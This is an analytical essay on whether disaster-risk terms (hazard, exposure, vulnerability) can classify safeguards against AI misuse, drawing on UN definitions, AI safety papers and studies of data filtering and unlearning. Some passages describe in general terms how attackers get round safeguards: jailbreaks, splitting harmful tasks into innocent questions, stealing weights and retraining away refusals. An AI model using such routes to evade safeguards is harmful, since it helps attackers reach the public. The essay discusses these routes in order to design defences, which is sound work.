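# Hazard, exposure and vulnerability as a way to classify safeguards against AI misuse

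## What do hazard, exposure and vulnerability mean?

Hazard, exposure and vulnerability are the three factors by which disaster researchers explain risk. A hazard is a source of possible harm, such as a river that floods. Exposure is what lies within its reach, and vulnerability is how easily those people and things come to harm. The usual shorthand is a multiplication:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

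A natural event does not cause a disaster on its own. An earthquake that would kill nobody under an empty desert may kill thousands under a city of unreinforced brick buildings. Planners therefore look at where people live and how they build, as well as the ground beneath them.

Writers on AI safety have borrowed the formula to describe the deliberate use of AI systems to do harm. Safeguards could then be sorted by which part of the risk they reduce. Removing a dangerous skill from an AI model would lower the hazard, restricting who can use the model would lower exposure, and fixing known ways around its protections would lower vulnerability. Judging this proposal requires the terms' original definitions, which are more exact than their everyday meanings but less settled than the formula makes them look.

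### The United Nations definitions

The standard vocabulary comes from the UN General Assembly's *Report of the open-ended intergovernmental expert working group on indicators and terminology* (2016), which sets out the work of a group of experts that UN member states nominated. The group defined a hazard as a process, phenomenon or human activity that may cause death, injury, damage to property or the environment, or social and economic disruption. Each hazard has a location, an intensity, a frequency and a probability. Because the definition includes human activity, factory explosions, chemical spills and dam failures count as hazards, though the group left out armed conflict. The group also distinguished a hazard, such as a river that can burst its banks, from a hazardous event, which is the hazard occurring at a particular place and time, such as a flood in a particular March.

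Exposure is the presence of people, housing, infrastructure and other assets in hazard-prone areas. Analysts can measure it by counting, for example, the residents or hospitals in an area. Exposure doesn't depend on sturdiness, so a concrete tower and a tent on the same flood plain are both exposed.

Sturdiness is part of vulnerability, which the group defined as the conditions that make a person, community, asset or system more susceptible to a hazard's effects. These conditions can be physical, such as weak walls, or social, economic or environmental.

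A fourth term, coping capacity, is the ability of people, organisations and systems to manage adverse conditions with the skills and resources they have. The working group included it when defining disaster risk as the potential loss of life, injury or damage over a specific period, "determined probabilistically as a function of hazard, exposure, vulnerability and capacity". Other bodies don't treat capacity as a separate factor. The World Bank, for example, counts an inability to cope as part of vulnerability.

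These terms all depend on specifying who or what could be harmed, which disaster researchers call the element at risk. The choice of element changes the analysis. A dam protects the residents of the valley below from floods, but for the company that owns it, the dam is itself an exposed asset. The dam is also a source of danger to those residents because it could fail, and the UN lists dam failure as a hazard.

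### One town, three ways to halve the loss

An example with invented figures shows how the factors combine. A town has 1,000 houses on a flood plain, each worth $200,000, so $200 million of property is exposed to flooding. The chance of a flood in any year is 1 in 50, and a flood destroys 30 per cent of each house's value. The average loss per year is 0.02 × $200 million × 0.3, or $1.2 million.

| Measure | Factor it lowers | Calculation | Average yearly loss |
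|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.02 × $200m × 0.30 | $1.2m |
| A reservoir upstream makes floods half as frequent | Hazard | 0.01 × $200m × 0.30 | $0.6m |
| The council buys out 500 of the houses and bans rebuilding | Exposure | 0.02 × $100m × 0.30 | $0.6m |
| Owners flood-proof their houses, so that a flood does half the damage | Vulnerability | 0.02 × $200m × 0.15 | $0.6m |

Hazard, exposure and vulnerability do not include coping capacity, such as the pumps, temporary housing and emergency funds that shorten people's suffering after a flood. An analyst who wants to include it must either add a fourth factor or count it under vulnerability.

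Some measures are harder to classify. Suppose the town builds an embankment instead of a reservoir. The river rises as high and as often as before, but the water stays out of the streets. The embankment has lowered exposure if the hazard is defined as a high river, but it has lowered the hazard itself if that is defined as water in the streets. The UN working group listed dams and embankments as examples of prevention, which it described as reducing vulnerability and exposure. Early warning is also hard to classify. *The concept of risk in the IPCC Sixth Assessment Report* (Reisinger, Howden and colleagues, 2020), guidance for writers on the UN's climate science panel, placed warning systems under vulnerability, although warnings often save lives by prompting people to leave, which reduces their exposure.

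The choice of which factor to credit matters little for the town's accounts, because the average loss falls by the same amount either way, as long as the analyst credits only one factor. The choice matters much more to someone who wants to classify measures by the factor they lower.

### What the multiplication sign claims

Taken literally, the formula implies that there is no risk if any factor is zero. If there are no floods, no houses on the flood plain, or only houses that water cannot damage, there is no loss, however high the other two factors are. The formula also implies that cutting any factor by the same proportion has the same effect. As the table shows, halving any one of them halves the loss. If that holds, a council can choose the cheapest way to halve a factor, regardless of which factor it is.

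It also follows that each measure saves less money once another is in place. Flood-proofing saves the town $600,000 a year on its own but only $300,000 if the reservoir already exists. All three measures together cut the annual loss to $150,000, an eighth of its original level.

These results rest on an unstated assumption that changing one factor doesn't change the others. Suppose the reservoir makes the flood plain look safe, so developers build another 1,000 houses there. The chance of a flood has halved, but the property within reach has doubled, so the average loss is back at $1.2 million.

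A further simplification is the use of a single number for the hazard. Floods come in many sizes. The UN disaster-risk office's reference page, PreventionWeb's *Disaster risk*, accordingly describes the hazard part of a risk assessment as the probability of a certain intensity at a given place. The careful version of the formula does the multiplication separately for each size of flood and adds up the results:

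Risk = p₁E₁V₁ + p₂E₂V₂ + p₃E₃V₃ + …

Here p is the yearly probability of a flood of a given size, E is the value of the property it reaches, and V is the share of that value it destroys. Door barriers that hold back half a metre of water lower V for small floods but do nothing against a two-metre flood. "Halving vulnerability" therefore has a clear meaning only when a measure halves the damage from floods of every size. A measure that works against only some sizes may still be worth buying, but its value depends on how likely those floods are and how much damage they do.

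Many people who write the multiplication sign do not intend any of this arithmetic. PreventionWeb, in a version updated in November 2026, calls disaster risk "the product of" the three factors and also the consequence of an "interaction" between them. The UN working group said only that risk is "a function of" the factors, which could mean almost any formula. In this looser usage, the sign means that the factors act jointly and that all of them deserve attention. An increase in one factor will normally raise the risk if the others stay the same, but nobody can say by how much, or whether halving one factor would reduce the risk as much as halving another.

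The loose sense works well for drawing up a checklist. But it is a mistake to justify the formula in the loose sense, because that is easier to defend, and then draw a conclusion that only the strict sense supports. One such conclusion is that when one factor is close to zero, the others hardly matter.

### How the field varies the formula

Disaster and climate researchers have themselves rewritten the formula to suit their purposes. The version with the most explicit arithmetic belongs to INFORM, an index that the European Commission maintains with UN agencies and humanitarian organisations in order to score countries by their risk of a humanitarian crisis. INFORM's *Methodology* starts from the plain three-factor product and changes it to:

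Risk = ∛H × ∛V × ∛C

Here H is a score for hazard and exposure combined, V is a score for vulnerability, and C is a score for how much a country lacks the capacity to cope.

The developers merged hazard with exposure, reasoning that without physical exposure there is no risk, however severe the event. They also moved physical vulnerability, such as how well buildings withstand a particular hazard, into that merged dimension. The vulnerability dimension now covers only the population's social and economic condition. They score coping capacity as a lack of capacity, so that a higher number is worse in every dimension.

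Each dimension has a score from 0 to 10. The risk score is the geometric mean of the three scores, calculated by multiplying their cube roots, so it stays on the same scale. A country with scores of 8, 5 and 5 gets a risk score of about 5.8. If it halves the 8 to a 4, its risk score falls to about 4.6. Countries rank in the same order with or without the cube roots. Halving any one of the three scores still has the same effect, but it now lowers the risk score by about a fifth instead of the half that the plain product would give.

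In principle, the formula also keeps the rule that a zero in any dimension makes the overall risk zero. Scores of 0, 10 and 10 have an ordinary average of 6.7 but a geometric mean of 0. *JRC Statistical Audit of the INFORM Risk index* (Lagüera González and Smallenbroek, 2024) describes the dimensions as "non-substitutable" for a similar reason, since strength in one cannot simply make up for weakness in another. Actual countries do not reach zero, though, and *Index for Risk Management INFORM Concept and Methodology Report* (Marin-Ferrer, Vernaccini and Poljansek, 2017) notes that only some of the hazard and exposure indicators can be zero. It adds that the formula gives extra influence to vulnerability and coping capacity, which make up two of the three dimensions and are the parts that disaster-reduction programmes can do most to change. The formula therefore partly reflects a choice about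 what the index should draw attention to.

Climate scientists have instead moved towards a richer description of risk with less arithmetic. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, needed one meaning of risk for all its working groups. In its 2020 guidance, Reisinger and colleagues wrote that the risks of climate impacts result from "dynamic interactions" between hazards and the exposure and vulnerability of the affected people or ecosystems. "Dynamic" means that each factor can change over time, including through deliberate decisions. They warned writers not to say that flood risk is rising if they have looked only at how often or how badly rivers flood, because the consequences also depend on who is exposed and how well protected they are.

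The same guidance added the risk that responses to climate change can fail or cause harm elsewhere. Growing fuel crops on a very large scale, for instance, could threaten food supplies. Reisinger and colleagues stated that the hazard, exposure and vulnerability scheme does not generally apply to such risks, because the climate may play no direct part in them. Two years later, Ara Begum, Lempert and colleagues (2022), in *Point of Departure and Key Concepts*, the opening chapter of an IPCC report, treated responses as altering all three factors and said they can create new hazards. The houses behind the reservoir are an example of this wider problem. If a protective measure can change the other factors, a planner cannot predict its effect on the total risk from its effect on one factor alone.

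### The AI terms

An AI model is a trained computer program that turns an input, such as a typed question, into an output, such as text or code. Misuse occurs when a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm, for example to write software that steals passwords. A safeguard is any measure meant to make misuse less likely, less successful or less damaging.

Developers train many models to refuse dangerous requests. A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to give help that it is meant to refuse, usually through a carefully worded prompt. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download, run and alter, because its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are public. The developer cannot take back copies that people have downloaded. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), by a group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio,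 estimated that open-weight models are less than a year behind the best closed ones.

Three kinds of safeguard correspond to the proposed sorting:

- Capability removal makes a model lack a dangerous skill or body of knowledge. Developers attempt it by filtering the data from which the model learns, or by "unlearning", which means further training to erase what it has already learned.
- Access control limits who may use a model, or one of its functions, and on what terms. Identity checks and restricted release to approved laboratories are examples.
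- An attack-specific patch blocks a known way of getting round a model's safeguards, and perhaps close variants of it.

Developers usually combine safeguards during training, at release and in later monitoring, so that if one fails, the others may still prevent harm.

Some disaster terms already have other meanings in AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines a vulnerability as a weakness or flaw in a system that a malicious actor could exploit. Computer security uses the word in the same way, for a particular flaw that an engineer can find and fix. In the UN sense, vulnerability is a condition that varies in degree and can belong to a person or a community as well as a machine. The report's glossary also defines "AI exposure" as the degree to which AI could affect a job or work activity, not as being in the path of a hazard. It defines risk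 as the combination of a harm's probability and severity, without dividing it into hazard, exposure and vulnerability. A security engineer and a disaster planner could therefore agree that a safeguard "reduces vulnerability" while the engineer means a flaw in the software and the planner means the condition of the people an attack would hurt.

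## How have these terms been applied to AI safeguards, and are they applied consistently?

Research agendas for safer AI systems introduced the terms hazard, exposure and vulnerability to writing on AI, and proposals for applying European AI law used them a little later. Most of these works cover more than misuse. They explain the terms with everyday examples, such as wet floors and chemical plants, and use them more consistently in those examples than in the AI applications that follow.

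### From wet floors to AI models

An early version appears in an appendix footnote to *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021), which lists research problems in machine learning, the technique by which programs learn from data. The paper suggests thinking of risk as a hazard's prevalence multiplied by the amount of exposure to it and by its harmful effect. For example, a wet floor is a hazard. The risk is lower if a fan dries the floor faster, if people heed the warning sign and so have less exposure, or if the people crossing are young adults, who are less physically vulnerable than the elderly.

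The footnote matches these to fields of AI research. The fan stands for systemic safety, which deals with the setting in which people build and use AI. The sign stands for monitoring, the detection of misuse and unexpected behaviour. Young people's sturdiness stands for robustness, a model's ability to withstand attacks and unusual situations. Alignment, the effort to make models pursue human values, has no counterpart in the floor example, but Hendrycks and colleagues added that it makes AI systems "inherently less hazardous".

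In the wet-floor example, the element at risk is a person who might slip, and the hazard is the floor. In the AI version, robustness makes systems less vulnerable, so the AI system is the element at risk, but under alignment the same system is the hazard.

A year later, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) moved the three-factor formula into the main text of *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, a guide to analysing catastrophes from which humanity could not recover. They called it a "notional equation" because the multiplication sign only indicates that the factors interact, and they used "hazard" to mean severity and prevalence together.

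| Risk | Lower the hazard | Lower the exposure | Lower the vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical leak from a plant | Use less dangerous chemicals | Build the plant far from populated areas | Give workers protective clothing |
| Car crash | Drive more slowly | Choose less dangerous roads | Wear a seatbelt |
| Data leak through an outside supplier | Use more trusted suppliers | Limit suppliers' access to the rooms that hold the data | Encrypt the data |

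In each case it is clear who or what would be harmed. The chemical plant involves two groups, since distance protects the neighbours and clothing protects the workers, but injuries to both count towards the harm from a leak.

The AI pairings are less clear because they protect different things. Hendrycks and Mazeika wrote that robustness reduces vulnerability, monitoring reduces exposure, alignment reduces the hazards inherent in a model, and systemic safety can reduce all three factors. But robustness protects the model from attackers, monitoring (in their worked example) reduces the exposure of the model's operator, and alignment protects anybody the model might hurt. Treating the model, its operator and the public as one element at risk requires an explanation of how damage to one becomes damage to another, which their guide doesn't give.

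The textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* splits hazard into probability and severity, which makes four factors. It reuses the wet-floor example but counts how long the floor stays slippery as part of exposure, so a fan would lower exposure. The 2021 footnote placed the fan under systemic safety. The textbook also uses "vulnerability" in two senses. It first links robustness research to the vulnerability of AIs to attack. Shortly afterwards, in an example about AI systems that exploit a badly chosen measure of success, it lists more robust AIs among the ways to reduce "our vulnerability". In a personal blog post, *How not to think about risk*, Swords combines both meanings in one sentence, saying that vulnerability falls when models become more robust to attack and when institutions and societies become harder to break.

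### The three factors and the EU's AI Act

A separate group of writers, working on the European Union's AI Act, took the terms directly from disaster research. The Act sorts AI systems into tiers of risk and imposes stricter duties on the higher tiers. *AI-Related Risk* (Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati, 2024) argues that separating hazard, exposure and vulnerability helps people understand where AI risks come from and intervene against them.

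In another paper, *AI-related Risk and Uncertainty*, the same three philosophers, Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati, showed that AI systems can be risky for different reasons. They pointed to AI that manages road traffic, where the hazard is high because a failure can cause fatal accidents. A system that recommends posts on a very large online platform (one with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU) may do little harm to any one person, but its exposure is very high because it reaches so many people. Robots in elderly care work with people whom a mistake could easily hurt, so the vulnerability is high.

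People are the element at risk in all of these cases, which makes this group more consistent than the first. Similar measures are still classified differently, however. Zanotti and colleagues listed moving polluting factories away from towns as a way to reduce the hazard, whereas Hendrycks and Mazeika had put the distance between a chemical plant and its neighbours under exposure. The classification depends on whether the hazard is the pollution at its source or the pollution where people live, which is the same ambiguity that made the town's embankment hard to classify.

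Zanotti and colleagues also said that withdrawing a dangerous technology from the market reduces the hazard. Withdrawal is the strictest form of access control, because nobody may have the product. If barring every user reduces the hazard, it would be odd to say that limiting an AI system to approved users reduces something else.

In *AI Risk Assessment*, the legal scholars and philosophers Novelli, Casolari and colleagues (2024) objected that the Act judges AI systems mainly by broad area of use. They summarised its idea of risk as hazard divided by safeguards. They proposed instead using the climate panel's three factors and a fourth, "response", which other climate researchers had added to cover existing measures against the risk. Their version of exposure includes rights and values as well as physical assets. For instance, an AI system that assesses asylum claims could affect the right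 to asylum and the applicants' privacy.

Novelli and colleagues classified institutional safeguards on the design and use of AI under response, but a lack of control bodies, procedures or policies under vulnerability. A new supervisory body would therefore improve both factors, and an analyst who scored each factor separately could easily count its benefit twice.

In *AI-related Risks*, a talk in Vienna in May, Schiaffonati (2026) extended this line of work to risks that arise when the separate risks of an AI system's parts and its surroundings combine.

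### A sorting for misuse safeguards

None of these authors assigns capability removal to hazard, access control to exposure and attack-specific patches to vulnerability. Their examples suggest this sorting, but it is a reconstruction. Removing a dangerous skill from a model resembles switching to safer chemicals in a plant, and admitting only approved users resembles keeping suppliers out of a firm's data room. A patch adds a little robustness, which Hendrycks and Mazeika had already placed under vulnerability.

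The reconstruction differs from the published pairings in one respect. Hendrycks and his co-authors paired exposure with monitoring and didn't give access control a separate place. The textbook also doesn't assign a factor to unlearning, which it recommends as a way to stop widely available AI systems from helping with bioweapons or cyberattacks. Flaws in the reconstruction therefore don't refute what Hendrycks and his co-authors wrote. The reconstruction is worth testing because it is a natural next step for a reader who wants to apply their formula to misuse.

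The test has to start with the element at risk, and there are two candidates.

On the model-level reading, the element at risk is the AI model together with its safeguards. The hazard is the people who try to misuse the model, including how many there are and how skilled and persistent they are. Exposure is how much access they have to the model. Vulnerability is how easily their attempts succeed. The damage occurs when the model gives dangerous help.

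On the society-level reading, the elements at risk are the people, institutions and infrastructure that an attack would harm. The hazard is an AI-assisted attack, described by its frequency and severity. Exposure is the people and systems within the attack's reach, and vulnerability is how badly the attack would damage them.

The table places ten safeguards under each reading.

| Safeguard | What it does | Model-level factor | Society-level factor |
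|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | Keeps dangerous material out of the training data | Exposure or vulnerability | Hazard |
| Unlearning | Suppresses a skill the model has already learned | Exposure or vulnerability | Hazard |
| Refusal training | Teaches the model to decline harmful requests | Vulnerability | Hazard |
| Input and output classifiers | Separate programs that flag or block harmful requests and answers | Vulnerability, or exposure if they stop a request before it reaches the model | Hazard |
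| Identity checks | Confirm who a user is before granting access | Exposure | Hazard |
| Account bans | Shut out users who break the rules | Exposure, or hazard if they deter others | Hazard |
| Weight security | Protects the model's parameters, or weights, from theft | Exposure or vulnerability | Hazard |
| Attack-specific patches | Block a known jailbreak | Vulnerability | Hazard |
| DNA synthesis screening | Checks orders for manufactured DNA against lists of dangerous sequences | None | Hazard |
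| Software hardening | Removes flaws from the software that hospitals, utilities and others run | None | Vulnerability |

The sorting classes data filtering and unlearning as ways to lower hazard, which they can't do on the model-level reading. Removing a skill from a model doesn't reduce the number of people trying to misuse it or make them less capable. It reduces what they get if they succeed. Similarly, moving valuables out of a house on a flood plain doesn't change the river. An insurer could say either that less property is exposed to flooding or that a flood would now do less damage.

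### Does each safeguard have one place?

A useful classification would put each safeguard under a single factor. On the model-level reading, only refusal training, identity checks and patches clearly fit under one, while five other safeguards could go under two. Weight security, for example, includes limiting how many staff can access the weights, which lowers exposure, and encrypting the weights so that a thief cannot use them, which lowers vulnerability.

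Some safeguards also combine two of the categories. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, describes a developer who keeps two versions of a model. Ordinary users get a version without a dangerous skill, which the developer might produce by filtering data or by unlearning. Users who have passed a review get the full version through a separate, secured connection. This removes the capability for ordinary users, but it is access control for the developer, who still runs the full version. Classifying the arrangement as lowering either hazard or exposure isn't useful, because the developer controls access by removing the capability.

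A classification should also cover every safeguard. The model-level reading has no category for DNA synthesis screening or for hardening other people's software. A company that refuses to make a dangerous DNA sequence can stop an attack even after an AI model has given the attacker full instructions, but under the model-level reading the damage has already occurred by then. The society-level reading covers all ten safeguards, but nine of them fall under hazard, so designers can learn very little from it about how those nine differ.

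On the society-level reading, no definition of the hazard separates capability removal, access control and patches into three factors. If the hazard is the existence of people who want to do harm, rather than an attack, one could say that developers' safeguards lower society's exposure, as an embankment between a river and a street lowers the street's exposure to floods. But all three safeguards would then fall under exposure, because each protects the public in the same way, by denying a would-be attacker some of the model's help.

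The last test is whether a safeguard stays in the same category when the element at risk changes. None of the ten keeps its main category in the table. An account ban that deters other attackers comes closest to an exception, because it lowers the hazard on both readings. The textbook suggests that reducing inequality and improving mental health could leave fewer people who want to use AI to cause harm, which would also lower the hazard on both readings.

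As the dam example showed, the same thing can belong to different categories depending on the element at risk, which is fine as long as analysts say which element they mean. But this sorting changes the element at risk partway through, and no single element makes all three of its statements true. "Capability removal lowers hazard" is true on the society-level reading, where the model is part of what threatens people, while "access control lowers exposure" and "patches lower vulnerability" are true on the model-level reading, where the model is the thing under threat.

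It is possible to rescue something from the mixture. A model's dangerous capability, the extent to which malicious people can reach it, and the ease with which they get past its protections do belong together. They jointly determine how much dangerous help the model gives:

Dangerous help = Capability × Attackers' access × Ease of getting past safeguards

If the multiplication sign is read loosely, this is a reasonable description of what a developer can influence. However, the result measures how much AI helps attackers, before any harm occurs. That help, along with whatever attackers could manage without AI, feeds into the hazard term of the society-level formula, which also includes the exposure and vulnerability of the people attacked. Someone who labels the three parts of the shorter formula "hazard", "exposure" and "vulnerability" may think it covers the whole risk, when it leaves out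 two of the three factors.

### Whose exposure?

The data-leak example shows why "exposure" came to seem like a good name for attackers' access. An untrustworthy supplier who enters the data room has reached the thing that could be damaged, so keeping the supplier out lowers the data's exposure in the sense that disaster researchers intend. The same is true when somebody tries to steal a model's weights, because the weights are then what could be lost.

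When a criminal misuses a model to write malicious software, the criminal is in contact with the model, but the damage falls on others, such as a hospital whose staff may never have used it. Access control reduces the contact between attackers and the model, whereas exposure in disaster science concerns the contact between the source of harm and its victims.

The difference matters because having fewer attackers reduces the number of attacks, while lower exposure in the disaster sense also limits how much a single attack can destroy. As an invented example, suppose 20 people want to use a model to attack hospitals, and 400 hospitals run software that the model can help them break into. If identity checks shut out 10 of the 20 and each attacker does the same amount of damage, the average loss from attacks with this model halves. But all 400 hospitals are still within reach, and one capable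 attacker among the remaining 10 might disable every one of them. If 200 hospitals instead disconnect the relevant systems from the internet, the average loss might also halve, and the largest possible loss falls to 200 hospitals.

The number of users can also be a misleading measure of exposure. In their online platform example, Zanotti and colleagues treated a large number of users as high exposure because the users could come to harm. An identity check on a chatbot also reduces the number of users, but it is meant to exclude people who might harm others. A regulator who counts users under "exposure" in both cases is therefore counting potential victims together with potential attackers.

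### Sorting by stage of defence

Shah and colleagues at DeepMind classify measures against misuse by where each one falls on an attacker's route from a request to serious harm, rather than by hazard, exposure and vulnerability.

Some measures apply when a developer makes a model available. The developer can change the model by training it to refuse harmful requests and by suppressing dangerous capabilities. Outside the model, the developer can monitor use for signs of misuse and restrict dangerous functions to approved users and purposes. Security measures protect the weights from theft. "Societal readiness" means using AI to strengthen society's defences, for example by quickly finding and repairing flaws in power companies' software.

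The order matters because some measures depend on others. An attacker might send requests through the ordinary service, perhaps after splitting a harmful task into innocent-looking questions. Another might weaken the model's refusals through a service that lets customers train it further on their own data. A third might steal the weights. A thief who runs the model on private computers avoids identity checks and monitoring, and can often remove the refusals with a little extra training. Shah and colleagues therefore describe security as protecting the other safeguards as well as the model. The three-factor sorting cannot show this dependence. It would list identity checks under exposure and refusal training under vulnerability, although a single theft can defeat both.

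DeepMind's categories overlap too. Unlearning is classed as capability suppression, but it is also a way to build the two-version access system. Banning a user who repeatedly triggers the monitors is both a response to monitoring and a restriction on access. DNA synthesis screening appears in the paper mainly as an example from another industry of how to check customers and their orders. It has no firm place among DeepMind's own measures, although it could stop an attacker that every AI safeguard missed.

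These overlaps cause fewer problems than those in the three-factor sorting, because the categories describe work that somebody has to do, and nobody needs to decide which quantity in a formula a ban has reduced. The categories also don't depend on the element at risk. For example, stealing the weights bypasses the monitoring whether the analyst is worried about the company or the public.

Shah and colleagues describe all of a developer's work against misuse as blocking bad actors' access to dangerous capabilities. Under this description, even unlearning limits access, because it leaves fewer of those capabilities for a bad actor to reach. They evidently saw no need to treat capability removal and access control as different kinds of risk reduction. This fits the society-level result, in which the two measures affect the public's risk in the same way.

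### What the three factors are still good for

The best defence of the three factors is that they can prompt useful questions even if they fail as a classification. The textbook argues that breaking a risk into parts helps people find practical ways to reduce it, even when they cannot put numbers on the parts. For example, people may be unable to make a virus less dangerous, but they can lower their exposure with masks and their vulnerability with vaccines, two measures that someone thinking only about the virus would overlook.

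The argument applies well to AI. Swords applies it to job losses, reasoning that if British politicians can't stop AI laboratories from improving their models, and keeping AI out of workplaces would have serious drawbacks, the practical option left is to make society less vulnerable to the effects. A government worried about misuse of an open-weight model is in much the same position, and has good reason to look at what the downloaded copies could be used to attack.

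This benefit depends on the society-level reading, in which the public is the element at risk. A designer who goes through the factors on that reading will think of hospitals, water companies and laboratories that make DNA. If the model is the element at risk instead, the designer will think of identity checks and patches, which a developer was likely to think of anyway.

Zanotti and colleagues make a stronger claim for hazard, exposure and vulnerability than the evidence supports. In *AI-Related Risk*, they call analysis by these factors particularly useful for general-purpose AI systems, which can do many tasks that their developers never specifically planned. In their paper on uncertainty, they say that all three factors are hard to estimate for such systems, because nobody can foresee every use or every person affected. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless "useful" means that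 the factors help people ask better questions about the risk, rather than measure it.

DeepMind's list already includes societal readiness, but as a single heading over very different measures. The factors help to separate them. For example, DeepMind suggests a system through which people report infections in their community, track their own risk and take precautions. If they respond by avoiding contact with the sick, the system lowers exposure. Repairing a power company's software lowers vulnerability. Testing waste water for signs of a new pandemic gives health services more time to react, which mostly adds to coping capacity.

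Analysts can also classify safeguards without using the three terms. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), a sample argument that a developer's safeguards are good enough, distinguishes between measures that reduce the expected harm from a successful attack and measures that reduce an attacker's chance of success. The second group covers both attackers who have no AI help and attackers who use a model without safeguards. DNA synthesis screening belongs in this group because it lowers the chance that a plan becomes a working weapon. Analysts can classify it this way without deciding whether it reduces hazard or vulnerability.

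None of the ten safeguards in the table lowers society's exposure. The three factors do make this gap easier to notice than this division or DeepMind's list does, and the gap should lead a designer to ask which people and systems need to be within an attacker's reach at all. A water company might find that its pump controls are connected to the internet only so that an engineer can check them from home, and then disconnect them. An AI developer is unlikely to propose that measure, because only the water company can carry it out.

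## Does removing a capability from a model remove the hazard?

The proposed classification treats capability removal as the only developer safeguard that lowers the hazard. That claim makes sense only on the society-level reading, where removal lowers the hazard if attackers get less help as a result. How much less help they get depends on how hard it is for them to restore the capability or get the same knowledge elsewhere.

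### Filtering the training data

A language model learns by predicting text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In pretraining, the first and longest phase, it trains on billions or trillions of tokens, mostly from the web, and learns whatever improves its predictions. Filtering removes material on a dangerous subject from this data before the model can learn from it.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered knowledge related to biological weapons out of a model's training data. They had an existing model extract key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. Any training document that contained at least two of those terms could then go to a classifier, a small program trained on labelled examples, which decided whether to keep it. More than 90 per cent of documents contained too few of the terms to need the classifier, so filtering used less than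 1 per cent of the computing that training required. For most of the training text, the team used a stricter filter that skipped the classifier and dropped every document the word list had caught, about 8 per cent of the total.

The team then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, and compared those trained on filtered text with one trained on unfiltered text. On the harder of two tests of weapons-related facts, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores for general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension did not fall. A model can often guess right without knowing any biology. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46 per cent on the original four-option questions. For one version of the test, the team therefore excluded questions that other models had answered correctly after seeing only the options.

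Dropping whole documents from the training data wastes harmless text and can miss a dangerous sentence in an otherwise harmless document. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. They chose medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to remove it while keeping biology. A classifier marked the medical words and phrases. In the more thorough version of the method, they replaced these with a blank marker, so the model never received them as input or learned to predict them. They trained models of between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters. The largest scored around chance on two medical exams. Compared with a model trained on unfiltered data, it did slightly worse in biology and about as well in other subjects.

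The headline figure is a 7,000-fold slowdown, meaning that the largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. Filtering whole documents gave a slowdown of about 30-fold. Both slowdowns grew with model size. They measure the model's lack of medical knowledge at release, not how hard it would be to train it in medicine afterwards.

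Filters also make mistakes. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the *Deep Ignorance* classifier caught 98 per cent of hazardous documents, but only 44 per cent of the documents it flagged were hazardous. Setting it to flag fewer documents would keep more harmless text but also let more hazardous text through.

Shilov and colleagues tried to make such errors matter less by reserving a small part of the network for the unwanted subject, so that they could find what the model had learned about it. Text that a classifier had assigned to the subject could change only the reserved part. Text labelled harmless passed through the network with that part switched off, and uncertain text trained the whole network as usual. After training, they set the reserved part to zero.

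The method removed knowledge of biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia, but the model learned everything else about 6 per cent more slowly. In a smaller experiment with English and Spanish stories, even unlabelled Spanish text mostly changed the part of the model reserved for Spanish, the unwanted subject. If a filter had missed the same text, the whole model would have learned from it.

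### Unlearning

A developer who finds a dangerous skill in a finished model would have to restart training to filter it out, so researchers have looked for ways to remove knowledge after training. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) provided a standard test and method for this work. The test has 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biological, chemical and computer security, and *Deep Ignorance* used the biology questions. Publishing dangerous questions would have helped attackers, so experts wrote questions about knowledge that leads up to the dangerous facts, is closely related to them or forms one component of them. A model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with an attack, but a model with a high score is not necessarily dangerous, because it may be unable to combine the facts into a working plan.

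Li and colleagues called their method CUT in one version of the paper, and later work cites it as RMU, short for representation misdirection for unlearning. As a model processes text, it turns each token into a long list of numbers, its internal representation, from which later parts of the network work out what comes next. RMU trains the model a little further so that these lists become useless for hazardous text and stay the same for ordinary text. In the form that later papers use, the training makes this quantity as small as possible:

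Loss = ‖h(hazardous text) − c·u‖² + α‖h(ordinary text) − h₀(ordinary text)‖²

Here h is the representation in the model being altered, h₀ is the representation in an untouched copy, u is a fixed random direction, and c and α are numbers the researchers choose. The first term shrinks as the representation of hazardous text moves towards a meaningless target. The second stays small as long as ordinary text produces the same representation as in the untouched copy. A larger α protects useful skills better but limits how much the dangerous ones can be disrupted.

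Li and colleagues found that their method lowered scores on the hazardous questions while mostly preserving general ability, and that adversarial prompts did not bring the knowledge back. They intended it for models that a company runs on its own servers. A jailbreak that gets past a model's refusal gains the attacker little if the model lacks the knowledge.

### How well does removal survive retraining?

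Unlearning mostly does not survive further training on open-weight models. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) reports that none of the methods it tested, including its own, resisted retraining. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) reports the same result for a range of well-known methods on an 8-billion-parameter model.

The review *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) reports that when outsiders test safeguards for open-weight models, the best ones withstand several hundred steps of hostile retraining, where a step is one round of adjustments to the model's parameters. Developers often report that their own safeguards withstand retraining on thousands of examples or more.

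Filtered models resist retraining for much longer. Those in *Deep Ignorance* resisted 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of text on the filtered subject. In other experiments, filtered models also resisted for longer, though the margins varied widely.

| Study | Largest model (parameters) | Subject removed | Resistance to retraining | Measured cost to other skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
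| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | Facts related to biological weapons | Document filtering: over 10 times that of defences added after training | None found in unrelated skills |
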